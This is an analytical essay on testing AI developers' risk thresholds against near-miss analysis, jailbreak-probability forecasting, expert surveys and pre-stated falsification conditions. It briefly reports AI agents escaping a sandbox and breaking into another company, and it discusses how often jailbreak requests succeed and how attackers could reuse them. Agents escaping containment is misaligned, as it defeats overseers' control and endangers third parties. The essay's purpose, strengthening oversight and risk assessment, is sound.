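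Some people feared that particle colliders might create black holes, or "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a black-hole risk below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it was, the risk from that alone would be 10⁻¹⁸, vastly larger than the estimate.

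An influential study of strange matter put the risk from an American collider at less than two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had around 30 steps, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of an error in each would mean about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found a flaw in the safety case, after the collider had been running for five years. Their correction lowered the estimated risk to less than one in a trillion per year, but nobody could have known that before checking.

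Several independent arguments are therefore better than one very precise argument. The later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate. If they didn't, other reasoning implied that they couldn't lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays should already have produced similar black holes without destroying the Earth. If that reasoning also failed, the survival of dense stars ruled out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. A disaster would require all of these arguments to fail. An AI developer could similarly support a low risk estimate with both capability tests and evidence about its safeguards, provided that a single mistake wouldn't undermine both.

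### What survivors cannot observe

Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case, which had relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions had not destroyed the Earth. If they had, nobody would be here to notice, so the Earth's survival may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) generalises this point, arguing that scientists who estimate risks from past frequencies systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy observers or prevent them from existing.

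Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives an eruption only one time in ten. About 500 planets have no eruption, and life survives on about 50 of the others. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Observers who took that as the true frequency would greatly underestimate the 50% chance of an eruption.

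The historical record leaves out the worst events, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this does not create a bias like ordinary survivorship bias. According to Thomas, the argument for a bias neglects a base rate. Our survival is itself evidence about the risk, and we should take it into account before looking at the details of the record.

Suppose we add 1,000 safer planets, where the chance of an eruption is only 5% but eruptions are just as deadly. Life survives on 955 of them. If we know only that life survived on our planet, the chance that it is a dangerous one falls from 50% to 37% (550 out of 1,505). If we then learn that it has had no eruption, the chance falls to 34% (500 out of 1,450). An outside observer who could have seen any result would also arrive at 34% after seeing no eruption. The absence of eruptions adds little, but only because survival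 had already provided most of the evidence.

The main question is whether people can treat their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed the alternative. A thought experiment suggests they can. A prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen and lives. The prisoner could not have observed being killed, but should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. This seems right, and it supports Thomas's position. Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that humanity's case is different, because many possible worlds may contain observers, all of whom will find that they survived.

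The dispute over observer selection makes no practical difference for most safety frameworks, because an incident that kills 50 people or costs $1 billion leaves plenty of witnesses. Observer selection matters only for claims about human extinction or something close to it, and the record is too short to help settle those. Even if we ignore observer selection, ten years of advanced AI without an extinction would give an upper bound of about 3 in 10 on the yearly risk of extinction.

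## Near misses, extrapolation and expert forecasts as indirect evidence

Nobody can wait 30,000 model-years to check a developer's estimate of a very rare event. Near misses, measurements of how close a model comes to failing a test, and expert forecasts are available much sooner, but they are evidence about catastrophes only if they are related to catastrophes in the way people assume.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

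A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyses near misses at reactors in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the idea to a 1978 review of the Rasmussen report, which recommended applying the report's methods to real incidents. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, another inquiry called for systematic study of operating experience across the industry.

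Analysts in the programme estimate how likely damage to the reactor's core was, given what had already failed. They treat those failures as certain and use a computer model of the plant to estimate the chance that everything else needed for an accident would also have failed. This chance is called the conditional core damage probability. An event usually counts as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

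In February 1996, a transformer at the Catawba plant in South Carolina shorted out during a storm, and a reactor lost its outside power. For nearly two and a half hours, one of the two emergency generators could not supply power either. The NRC put the conditional probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000.

Analysts arrive at such a figure with an event tree, which starts with what went wrong and branches at each later step that could succeed or fail. The tree below is far simpler than the NRC's model, and its probabilities are invented to give about the same answer. The second generator has a 5% chance of failing. If it does, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core, but the pump has a 10% chance of failing. Operators then have to restore power, and they fail 1% of the time if the pump is working and 30% of the time if it isn't, because without the pump they have much less time.

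| Second generator | Steam-driven pump | Power restored in time | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.95 |
| Fails | Works | Yes | Safe | 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.04455 |
| Fails | Works | No | Core damage | 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.00045 |
| Fails | Fails | Yes | Safe | 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.0035 |
| Fails | Fails | No | Core damage | 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0015 |

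The probabilities of the two paths to core damage add up to 0.00195, or about 2 in 1,000. If the second generator had also been out of action, the total probability would have been 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.30, or about 4%, 20 times as high.

The programme also covers faults found before any accident begins. For these, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a reactor normally has a 1-in-50,000 chance of core damage per year, and a broken generator raises that to 1 in 5,000. If the generator stays broken for three months, the added probability is (1/5,000 − 1/50,000) × 0.25, or about 1 in 22,000. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list was of this kind. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, inspectors found cracked nozzles and a damaged reactor vessel head, among other faults, and the NRC put the added probability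 at 6 in 1,000.

Near misses can be evidence against a claimed accident rate long before an accident happens. Suppose a developer claims at most one severe incident per 10,000 model-years. The first 100 model-years bring no severe incidents but five near misses, each of which had a 1-in-100 chance of becoming one. If every severe incident develops through a near miss like these, the claimed rate implies an average of at most one such near miss per 100 model-years, and the chance of seeing five or more would be at most about 0.4%. The absence of severe incidents alone would have shown only that the rate was probably below 3 per 100 model-years.

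### What an AI version would need

An AI version would first need a definition of the accident, such as the threshold in OpenAI's governance framework of 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident. Analysts would then have to list the steps between a failed safeguard and harm on that scale, and estimate how often each step fails.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had already escaped from their sandbox and broken into another company. Suppose an analyst thinks agents in that position have a 2% chance of attacking a target where severe harm is possible, a 20% chance of getting in if they attack, and a 25% chance of causing that harm once inside before anyone stops them. The conditional probability of severe harm is then 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 1 in 1,000, which would make the incident a significant precursor by the NRC's standard.

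These three figures are guesses. If each could be three times too high or too low, the answer could lie anywhere between 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 37. Nuclear analysts can draw on long records of how often generators fail to start. AI developers could start building similar records by testing, for example, how often monitoring catches an agent that has already left its sandbox. They would have to test each step under the conditions earlier failures create, because agents clever enough to escape are probably also better than average at getting into other systems.

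Analysts would also need reports of failures that hurt nobody, which US nuclear plants must file by law. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 reports in 2024. The first screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. A tenth precursor, which the plant had not reported, came from an inspection finding. California's reporting law would not cover most AI near misses, so analysts would not see them.

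The timing of failures also matters. The NRC gives the example of a generator that fails its monthly test and turns out to have been broken since the previous test. For five days of that month, the plant's other generator was out for planned maintenance. Neither problem is very serious alone, but for those five days the plant had no working generator. Similarly, an AI developer could have a sandbox flaw that lasts three weeks and monitoring that is off for two of those days. To notice the overlap, the developer would need a record of when each safeguard was working, including those that staff switched off for good reasons.

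Finally, someone other than the developer should do the analysis. In 1998 the NRC's commissioners told staff to keep the assessment of operating events independent of reactor licensing. Plant operators get 30 days to comment on a precursor analysis before the NRC publishes it.

### Luck or resilience

Enough of the defences at Catawba worked that a supporter of the plant could cite the event as evidence that the plant was resilient. Hunter's report similarly notes that precursors did not become significantly more frequent nationally between 2015 and 2024, and concludes that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are working.

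The conditional probability helps to separate resilience from luck. If it is one in a million, the plant still had strong defences left and the event is mostly good news about the design, whereas one in ten means the plant was lucky. The accuracy of this probability depends on the analyst's estimate of how reliable the remaining defences were, and someone impressed by the plant's escape may think that estimate is too pessimistic.

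Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to be good, failing 1% of the time, or bad, failing 50% of the time. After it holds once, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to 66%. After it holds five times, the probability is 97%. A single near miss is therefore conclusive evidence that the earlier safeguards failed, but only weak evidence that the last one is good. For example, the safe Lion Air landing the day before the crash was only weak evidence that the last safeguard was good.

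It also helps to decide beforehand how many near misses are too many. The NRC (1999) had a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year, so two in one year would have been a failure even if the reactors had withstood both. The drawback of such a goal for AI developers is that they would be reporting on themselves, and a developer that has promised few near misses has a reason to overlook some.

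### Small incidents and large ones

Another objection is that frequent small incidents may have different causes from rare large ones. A developer might halve the number of users who trick its chatbot into swearing without making it any harder for a spy to steal the model's weights.

The nuclear data partly support this worry. Hunter found that two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 made up about 65% of the total risk from precursors. Preventing half of the other 72 would have removed less than a fifth of the total. The longer record is also uneven. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 exceeded one in a million, 26 exceeded one in 1,000, and three exceeded one in ten.

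The programme excludes events that could not lead to core damage and weights the rest by how close they came to causing it. A simple count of near misses would have given the two most serious events of the decade the same weight as each of the other 72.

But weighting works only for accidents the model includes. One of the three gravest events in the longer record was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. In 2024 most of the NRC's plant models still left out fires and floods inside the plant, and analysts had to assess those separately, often without an exact figure. An AI developer with no tier for persuasion would probably have no event tree for it either, so its near-miss analysis would do little to show whether its tiers covered the right risks. Developers could copy a partial remedy from the NRC's screening rules, which let reviewers refer any event for further analysis if, in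 their experience, it could have led to core damage, even if it meets none of the other criteria.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A test can also show how close a model came to failing. If a model refuses a dangerous request, the tester normally records a pass. But a model's output is partly random, so the same request might succeed once in every 1,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the request's elicitation probability and uses it to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more requests than anyone can test.

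The method concentrates on the riskiest requests:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each request in the test.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only one request in *n* reaches. Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of 1/*n* is roughly a straight-line function of this score: ln(1/*n*) = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*.
4. Fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test.
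5. Solve for the score at a larger *n*, and convert it back into a probability:

*Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

*p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*)))

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

In a simplified example with 1,000 test requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%. The line through these two points has *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4.

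| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would very probably have seen no failures. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate would then have been 3 per 1,000 requests, the same as for a much safer model that never came close to failing. The tester can tell the two models apart by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure.

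Small risks add up across many requests and agents, so the total risk can be high even when no single request looks alarming.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 topics in chemistry and biology. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less computation than generating and judging thousands of answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, 72% were. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests, not just the riskiest.

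The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, where confusing one in a billion with one in a million may not matter much. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

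The method assumes that requests after release will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model, which their experiments did not allow for. In the example above, the riskiest of 100,000 requests works about 2% of the time. An attacker who finds it and sends it 200 times has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker posts it on a forum, it will become more common than one request in 100,000.

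The test must also be large enough to show how the riskiest requests behave, and the ten highest scores can vary a lot between samples. Jones and colleagues made forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. They expect the line to continue at the scale of real products, which handle billions of requests, but have not shown that it does.

These forecasts are most useful for testing safeguard claims. Suppose a developer says that none of its model's first 100,000 requests will have more than a 1% chance of getting a dangerous answer. A forecast of 2.1% for the riskiest of those requests is a good reason to doubt the claim before release. The forecast may be wrong, so it doesn't refute the claim, but the developer can check by measuring the requests that arrive after release. The method doesn't address whether a dangerous answer leads to harm.

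### Predicting when a model will reach the next tier

Developers can follow the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks them for a different kind of forecast. For each risk with tiers, they have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

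A range such as "2027 to 2030" is hard to score, because the developer may be 50% sure of it or 95% sure. A probability distribution is better because it makes that confidence explicit. Suppose two developers forecast in January 2027 when they will first exceed their highest tier, and both exceed it in June 2028.

| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
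| What happened | No | Yes | Yes | |
| Developer A's forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.11 |
| Developer B's forecast | 5% | 10% | 30% | 0.43 |

Developer A had a much better Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities. But the three columns depend on one arrival date, so A may have been lucky. To find out who forecasts well, the EU's AI Office would need to compare many forecasts across several risks and companies.

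A developer can also make its own forecast come true by delaying a training run or interpreting a threshold generously. Precautionary classification can make it unclear whether a forecast was right. OpenAI made its precautionary announcement about Astra in August 2026, 25 days before the Critical designation on September 1. If OpenAI had predicted that it would reach that level by the end of August, it could have cited the announcement to claim it was right, and a critic could have cited the designation to say it was wrong. A forecast can be scored fairly only if it specifies which kind of classification counts, who decides, and which version of the framework applies.

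### What experts expected of AI and biology

Developers may also draw on expert surveys when they make these estimates. One of the most relevant appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the probability in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants then estimated how that probability would change if AI acquired certain abilities.

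| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

A tier scheme needs conditional estimates like these, which attach a quantity of harm to a capability, but it usually lacks them. The last two rows imply that the protections would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average, since 0.85% of 100,000 is 850. This figure is rough because the median expert in one row need not be the median expert in the other. The reduction can't all be attributed to AI developers' safeguards, because the experts judged those safeguards together with a law for other companies.

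Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. It judged that models had probably also reached a second milestone, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

That suggests that experts underestimate how fast AI will advance, but the institute's later survey found the opposite error. It asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The typical virologist expected 40% of the novices with models to finish the core tasks, and the typical tournament forecaster expected 16%. The true figure was 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the differences between these small groups are noisy. Even so, assuming that AI is always further ahead than experts think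 would not correct both surveys, because people expected models to take longer to pass a written test than they did, but overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory.

### A doubling time that kept shrinking

Trends in test results can also mislead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied.

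In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could reliably complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Eight hours is about five doublings from there, which would take more than three years at the first rate and almost two at the second. But by May 2026, AISI had reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more. A developer that had planned its next safeguards around either doubling time could have been caught unprepared.

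Six tasks are not many, and for most of its tasks AISI relied on experts' guesses about how long people would take. It also limited how much text models could process on each task, because without the limit they succeeded too often for it to calculate a time. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is removed, and other measurements give similar rates. AISI puts the doubling time for METR's software tasks at about 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, which ran its own cyber tests, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

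AISI did not offer its curve as a prediction, and says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. But if someone uses such a curve as a forecast, the direction of its revisions matters. A good forecaster's revisions should be about as likely to go up as down, because a forecaster who expects to lower an estimate later should lower it now. Two surprises in the same direction could be chance, but five would suggest that the method was too slow to respond.

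### Wrong about the date, right about the danger

When a capability arrives early, the forecast of its date was wrong, but the judgment of how dangerous it is may still be right. Suppose a developer expects its first Tier 3 model in 2029 and builds one in 2027. The developer needs the Tier 3 safeguards two years sooner than planned, but the early arrival doesn't make its reasons for requiring them any stronger or weaker.

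The experts in the biology survey were wrong about when AI would match top virologists on the test, but their estimate that the risk would then be 1.5% could still be too high, too low or correct.

The two beliefs are related, however. An early result may mean that the test was easier than the experts had supposed. An expert who thought only a very advanced AI could pass might have given 1.5% as the risk from an AI that advanced, and would lower the estimate on learning that o3 had passed. The institute's second survey is weak evidence of something like this. It took place after o3's result, yet the median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. Most of the participants may not have taken the first survey, and the question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But if they had shared the first group's view of what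 the test meant, their estimate should have been nearer 1.5%.

Waiting to see whether an epidemic occurs would be too slow a way to decide between the two figures, because about 250 years would have to pass without one to shift the odds by a factor of 20.

Evidence about how the capability leads to harm can change people's minds much sooner. Three months after the second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute told participants how the novices had done and asked them to estimate the risk again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Based on their answers, the median would rise to 1.3% if half of the novices with models completed the core tasks in a future trial.

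## How a framework can state in advance what would prove it wrong

The forecasters decided what the novices' results meant for their own estimates only after seeing those results. A developer can decide beforehand what a result would mean for its framework by writing falsification conditions into it. A falsification condition is an observation, named in advance, that would show one of the framework's claims to be wrong. Regulators and developers have already written parts of such conditions.

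### Clauses that already exist

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to requiring a framework to state in advance what would prove it wrong. A developer that signs it must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, with at least one tier above any the model has reached. The developer must also explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and must leave a safety margin. When choosing the margin, it must consider how accurate similar past assessments were, so a developer whose earlier tiers proved too lax should leave a larger one.

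By the time it releases a model, the developer normally gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". If one of them occurs, the developer must update the report. Serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar one can also require an update, as can new findings that cast doubt on the tests.

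A separate clause requires the developer to reassess the framework itself every 12 months, or sooner if the developer has reasonable grounds to think it has become inadequate. Serious incidents and near misses can be such grounds, even when they involve another developer's model, because the clause includes "similar models". The Hugging Face incident was arguably a reason for every signatory with comparable models to reassess its framework.

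A justification can stop holding without having been wrong. Suppose a developer writes that its argument will no longer hold if the model gets new tools. When that happens, the argument has expired, but it may have been sound until then. The developer risks being proved wrong if it writes instead that the argument fails if an outside team completes an attack with tools the developer has already tested. The code accepts both kinds of condition, so a developer could list ten conditions without including any that would show its argument was wrong.

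The public may never see either kind of condition. The AI Office gets the report with almost nothing removed, but the developer has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level but doesn't have to include the conditions, so a developer could fail by its own standard without anyone outside the AI Office finding out.

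OpenAI describes its governance framework as the public summary of the framework that the code requires. OpenAI promises that its reports on individual models will document the conditions under which its justification for a model "may no longer hold", but the governance framework gives no examples of these conditions. OpenAI also promises to update a report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. It mentions serious incidents as a possible cause, but not near misses, which the code does mention. It says it will reassess the framework at least once a year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

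METR (2025) has drafted an example framework that is based on the code and includes a section on what should trigger a reassessment. A developer could publish its own triggers in a similar section, even if it kept some details confidential.

Anthropic relies more on looking back. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, which has to discuss whether it has crossed any thresholds, how its safeguards have changed and which of its goals it missed. It must also review whether some earlier decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable given what it has learned since. This is a useful check, but the reviewers know how things turned out. They could judge the decisions more fairly if Anthropic had recorded, at the time, what would have changed its mind.

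The AI Act has rules for revising its tiers. As adopted in 2024, Article 7 lets the European Commission add a use to the high-risk list if it falls within a listed area and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider, among other things, whether the use has already caused harm. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as this does not lower overall protection. Article 112 requires a yearly review of the lists of high-risk and banned uses.

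These rules allow for error in both directions, which few developers' frameworks do. But they don't specify how much harm is enough to add a use, or how long a use must go without causing harm before the Commission removes it. Two officials could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same record without breaking the rules.

### What has moved Anthropic's lines

Anthropic publishes a reason for each change to its policy, so readers can check whether it moved its thresholds because of evidence or for some other reason.

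| Version | Change | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Its ASL-3 security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The main weapons threat comes from many people using an unguarded model, more probably through a jailbreak than through theft | Argument about the threat |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry | A developer that paused alone could leave less careful rivals to set the pace | Competition |
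| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops fixed lists of controls for future models | Such lists are too rigid | Feasibility |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Defines a doubling of AI progress more precisely | Readers found the wording unclear | Clarification |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel weapons | The new wording tracks the threat better | Argument about the threat |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown in progress | The question had come up in discussion, and the threshold was hard to apply | Clarification and feasibility |

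None of these entries in the change log cites an incident, a trial or a measurement showing that a line was in the wrong place. Some of the changes may still be right, and the argument about insiders is plausible. But Anthropic accepted that argument in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model, so it relaxed the standard just when it needed to meet it.

The 2026 rewrite made the largest change. GovAI notes that the old policy had included a commitment to pause. Anthropic worried that if it paused while others carried on, it would lose its ability to do safety research and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its reason was a forecast about competitors, which it could have made testable by saying how many developers it expected to carry on without strong safeguards, and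 by when.

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 set it at the point where AI would compress two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant the pace. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together make a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

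The July change dealt with a harder case, in which progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it steady. AI has then doubled the pace from what it would otherwise have been, but nobody would see any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

That is a sensible reading, but it makes the threshold harder to cross, and it took effect on July 8. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not. The timing may be a coincidence. Anthropic could have removed the doubt by reporting where it stood under both the old and new wording.

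Zinner also shows that readers learn little when a company reports only that a measurement is below a threshold, without giving the measured value. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. The public statement was true, but it would also have been true if the factor had been 1.2. In Anthropic's own example, a factor of 1.97 means a gain of about 76 times a year (9^1.97), compared with 81 times at the threshold.

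On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because a doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it. The rule makes sense because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research behind them has happened, and Anthropic admits that it has missed an acceleration before.

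As Zinner points out, Anthropic didn't say which models it was counting on, how large the speed-up would be, or when it would happen. Without a date, no later observation could show that the determination was wrong. If Anthropic had forecast that progress would reach double the old pace by the end of 2027, anyone with access to the figures could check the forecast in 2028.

The requirements for the determination are also unclear. Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. The company now says it has met that threshold, but it doesn't think its newest released model has. Anthropic could therefore argue that the rule does not apply yet. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement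 threshold* reports that the company is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models, so the policy may change again.

### The six parts of a condition

A usable falsification condition needs six parts:

1. **Claim.** Which of the framework's claims is at stake: placement, threshold, safeguard, ordering or coverage.
2. **Observable.** What people would see if the claim were false.
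3. **Trigger level.** How much of it they would have to see.
4. **Exposure and period.** The amount of use or testing over which they count.
5. **Judge.** Who decides whether the condition has been met.
6. **Consequence.** What the developer then has to do.

The first four resemble the safety performance indicators used for self-driving vehicles. The last two matter more for AI developers, who often judge their own models and choose their own response.

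Leaving out any one part lets the developer avoid being proved wrong. For example, without a clear trigger level, it is ambiguous whether Anthropic crossed a threshold of 2 when METR estimated that its benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had not crossed it if the central estimate must reach 2, but had if the interval only needs to include 2. A developer could choose either rule, but it should choose before it sees the estimate.

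Anthropic has already published one test that has most of the parts. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It planned to report a comparison of the two sets of findings by January 1, 2027, and said it was moderately confident of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on October 6, after comparing its findings with those from bounties that ran from April to September.

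| | EU code, reports on models | Anthropic, automated research | Anthropic, jailbreak goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model's risks are acceptable | AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress | Anthropic finds jailbreaks at least as well as outsiders do |
| Observable | Conditions the developer lists | Growth in overall capabilities | Jailbreaks each side finds |
| Trigger level | Something "materially" undermines the justification | Twice the old pace | Findings at least as substantial |
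| Exposure and period | Usually an update every six months for the most capable models | Baseline of at least three model generations | By January 1, 2027 |
| Judge | The developer, with the AI Office able to read the report | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Consequence | A new assessment, and limits on the model if the risk is unacceptable | Planned security, monitoring and alignment work | A public grade |

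The jailbreak goal is the clearest of the three because anyone can understand what would have counted as failure. Failure would have shown that Anthropic was worse at testing its safeguards than it had hoped, not that a tier was wrong. A falsification condition applies the same method to a claim about risk by stating in advance what would prove the claim wrong.

### A condition for a cyber tier

Suppose a developer uses OpenAI's three cyber tiers, and its threshold claim is that Tier 1 models are safe enough without special safeguards. Severe incidents, with losses of $1 billion or more, should be far too rare to count, so the developer chooses to count smaller incidents that should also be rare if the claim is true. An incident qualifies if people without professional training cause at least $10 million in losses and would probably have failed without the model.

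The developer claims there will be at most one qualifying incident per 100 billion sessions and expects about ten billion sessions a year, which implies at most 0.1 incidents a year. If each tenfold increase in losses makes an incident five times rarer, as in the earlier example of heavy-tailed losses, this limit corresponds to one $1 billion incident every 250 years.

| Part | If the threshold is too lax | If the tier is too strict |
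|---|---|---|
| Claim | Tier 1 models cause at most one qualifying incident per 100 billion sessions | With safeguards off, a Tier 2 model enables at least 30% of untrained teams to complete an attack on a reasonably well-defended practice network |
| Observable | Qualifying incidents | Teams that succeed |
| Trigger level | Two incidents | Two or fewer of 20 teams, in each of two trials |
| Exposure and period | Ten billion sessions, about a year | One month per team, with both trials in the first year |
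| Judge | Three outside investigators, appointed before release | Two outside testing organisations |
| Consequence | The developer withdraws the claim and gives Tier 1 models the Tier 2 safeguards within 30 days | The developer withdraws the claim and relaxes the safeguards in stages |

If the investigators find that one of the models involved had Tier 2 abilities, the placement claim is false, but the threshold might be fine. The developer should commit in advance to withdrawing at least one claim after two incidents, and let the investigators decide which. Otherwise it could keep both claims by citing doubt about which one was wrong.

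Google's cyber threshold includes expected harm, so Google could use a condition like this only if it defined the level by ability alone or set each model's level before counting incidents.

### One incident or two

If incidents happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chances of reaching each trigger are:

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λ)

P(at least two) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

| True rate per year | Chance of at least one incident | Chance of at least two incidents |
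|---|---|---|
| 0.1, the most the claim allows | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 9% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 2 | 86% | 59% |

The first row gives the chance of a false alarm, and the others give the chance of catching a false claim. With a trigger of two, the developer would almost never withdraw a true claim, but it would miss a rate 20 times too high in about four years out of ten. With a trigger of one, it would catch that rate 86% of the time but have a false alarm about once a decade. A developer with ten such conditions would have a false alarm nearly every year, and people would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

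A longer period helps. Over two years, a trigger of two would catch a true rate of two a year about 91% of the time, and the chance of a false alarm would still be under 2%. But customers and bystanders would be exposed for longer before anyone acted.

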